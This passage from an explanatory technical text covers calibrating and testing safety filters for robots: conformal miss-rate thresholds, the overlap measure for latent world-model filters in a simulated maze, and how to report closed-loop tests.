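If a new unsafe case comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. The classifier misses it only if it takes one of the lowest *k* places. The probability of that is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most *ε*.

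Kim and colleagues used this method to set the threshold for their rice-pouring robot. They had 50 recorded spills and chose a miss rate of 12%, so *k* was 0.12 × 51 = 6.12, rounded down to 6. The sixth-lowest predicted spill probability was 0.24 for the model with a touch sensor but only 0.02 for the model with a camera alone. With these thresholds, both filters let 14% of the spills through, close to the target, but the camera-only filter stopped about twice as many harmless pours. Calibration can hold a poor classifier to the chosen miss rate, but it causes more false alarms.

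The method needs at least 1/*ε* − 1 unsafe examples, or *k* would be zero. That is 19 examples for a miss rate of 5% and 99 for 1%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrates a warning system for a quadcopter on 25 unsafe trajectories, so the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. Adding recordings of safe flights reduced false alarms without weakening the guarantee.

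The conformal method requires only 19 examples for a 5% miss rate, while the 3/*n* rule requires about 60, because the conformal guarantee is an average over the sets of examples that the engineer might have collected. With 19 examples, the true miss rate averages 5%, but it exceeds 5% in 38% of calibrations and 10% in 14% of them. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that a particular threshold has a miss rate of at most 5% still needs 59 examples.

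The guarantee also applies to each new case separately, so misses can come in clusters. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision. It matters more to a company with a large fleet, where many warning systems might fail at once, for instance in the first fog of autumn. The researchers found that misses were not strongly correlated in two sets of real driving data.

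The most important condition is that new failures resemble the held-out ones. If the held-out failures were all staged, the guarantee covers only failures staged in the same way. Limits on false alarms depend on a similar condition. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the threshold of a monitor modelled on SAFE to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but the rate averaged 26.5% on held-out tasks.

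One remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that does this. Its false-alarm rate stayed at 8 to 9% in most simulated tests but rose to between 19% and 37% when changes in conditions compounded. The monitor updates its threshold only after successful runs. In one test, updating after every run cut the share of failures it caught from 94% to 29%, presumably because it came to treat the high scores of failed runs as normal.

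### How much a compressed representation makes a filter refuse

A filter can also refuse safe actions because its input doesn't distinguish them from dangerous ones. If a world model's compressed state leaves out an obstacle, a filter that relies on that state may receive the same input for a safe scene and a dangerous one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a way to measure this from labelled recordings.

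They divide the recorded steps into *cells*, each containing similar compressed states and similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe step. For example, suppose there are 100 safe steps in three cells:

| Cell | Safe steps | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse cells 2 and 3 to avoid accepting any recorded unsafe step. It then also refuses at least 60 of the 100 safe steps, so the overlap is 60%.

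The researchers tested this on a simulated ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. A block stands at a random position in the maze, where the camera can see it. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block, either during the action or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 runs with random actions. The researchers compared three designs:

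- The first trains a world model without safety labels and adds a classifier that reads its compressed state.
- The second also uses the safety labels to train the world model itself.
- The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate, smaller image encoder on the safety labels alone.

They calibrated each filter to a miss rate of 2%, using one unsafe action from each of 598 runs. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

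| | World model only | Labels added to world model | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions involving the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |

All three filters met the overall target, but the first missed 15% of the dangers caused by the block. It still met the target because most of the unsafe actions involved walls, which the filter can avoid using the ball's position. An engineer looking only at the overall miss rate would not notice that the filter did not account for the block. The camera had recorded the block, but the world model's compressed state did not retain it. Fixing this requires a different encoder, whereas the overheated wax in Kim and colleagues' experiment required another sensor.

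The overlap is useful for comparing encoders but doesn't predict how much a real filter will refuse. The trained classifiers can distinguish steps within a cell, so the first filter refused 30% of safe actions despite an overlap of about 97%. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. The separate encoder's overlap was 52–54% with half as many cells and 37% with twice as many, although it remained the lowest of the three. The results come from one simulated maze, and the researchers trained the first two designs only once each.

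### Testing the filter in control of the robot

A filter changes which states the robot visits, so accuracy on recordings can't show that the robot will be safe. When Mootz and colleagues had the planner steer the ball with each filter, the filters produced different results even though their miss rates were nearly identical. The table gives goals reached and runs stopped as shares of the 109 runs with a reachable goal, and collisions as shares of all 150 runs.

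| Filter | Goal reached | Stopped short of the goal | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| World model only | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Labels added to world model | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| Exact positions (for comparison) | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, but it hit a wall more often than with the other two designs. One likely reason is that the other two filters stopped the ball so often that it had fewer chances to hit anything. The researchers also calibrated the filters on random actions, so the guarantee does not extend to the actions that a planner chooses.

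The risk grows with the number of unsafe actions proposed. If a filter accepts 2% of unsafe actions and a planner proposes 50 of them during a shift, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, assuming the errors are independent.

The response to an alarm also needs testing. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored a simulated arm to many moments before each of 66 failures and tried different responses. In 14 failures, the policy had about an even chance of succeeding from at least one of those moments if it simply continued. That number rose to 34 when the arm could also stop, release the object and retract before continuing. With a deliberately weakened policy, the same manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

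A useful test therefore runs the policy, filter and response together, from the same starting positions with and without the filter. Its report should include:

- The number of runs and safety violations, with an interval that treats each run, or each group of related runs, as one observation.
- The share of tasks completed. A filter that never lets the robot move has no violations.
- The number of interventions, and how many were unnecessary. In a simulator, the engineer can check this by restoring the state and letting the policy continue without the filter.
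- The lead time between the alarm and the last moment at which the robot could still have avoided the failure.
- Separate results for each type of failure, including types that the engineer kept out of training.

Researchers often measure lead time against a more convenient reference point than the moment when failure becomes unavoidable. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* reports early alarms in 48% of failed runs on one set of tasks, but it counts an alarm as early if it comes before the shortest successful run would have ended, and the failure may already be unavoidable when the alarm comes. On Ahmed and colleagues' stove task, the median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, which doesn't show whether the robot could still have avoided the failure.

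An engineer can test how well a classifier detects unfamiliar types of failure by leaving one type out of its training data and then testing it on that type. If the staged failures are collisions with walls, chairs, glass doors and padded dummies, the engineer trains four classifiers, each without a different type. If the classifier trained without glass doors misses half the collisions with them, its low average miss rate on familiar types is weak evidence that it will detect a hazard nobody staged.
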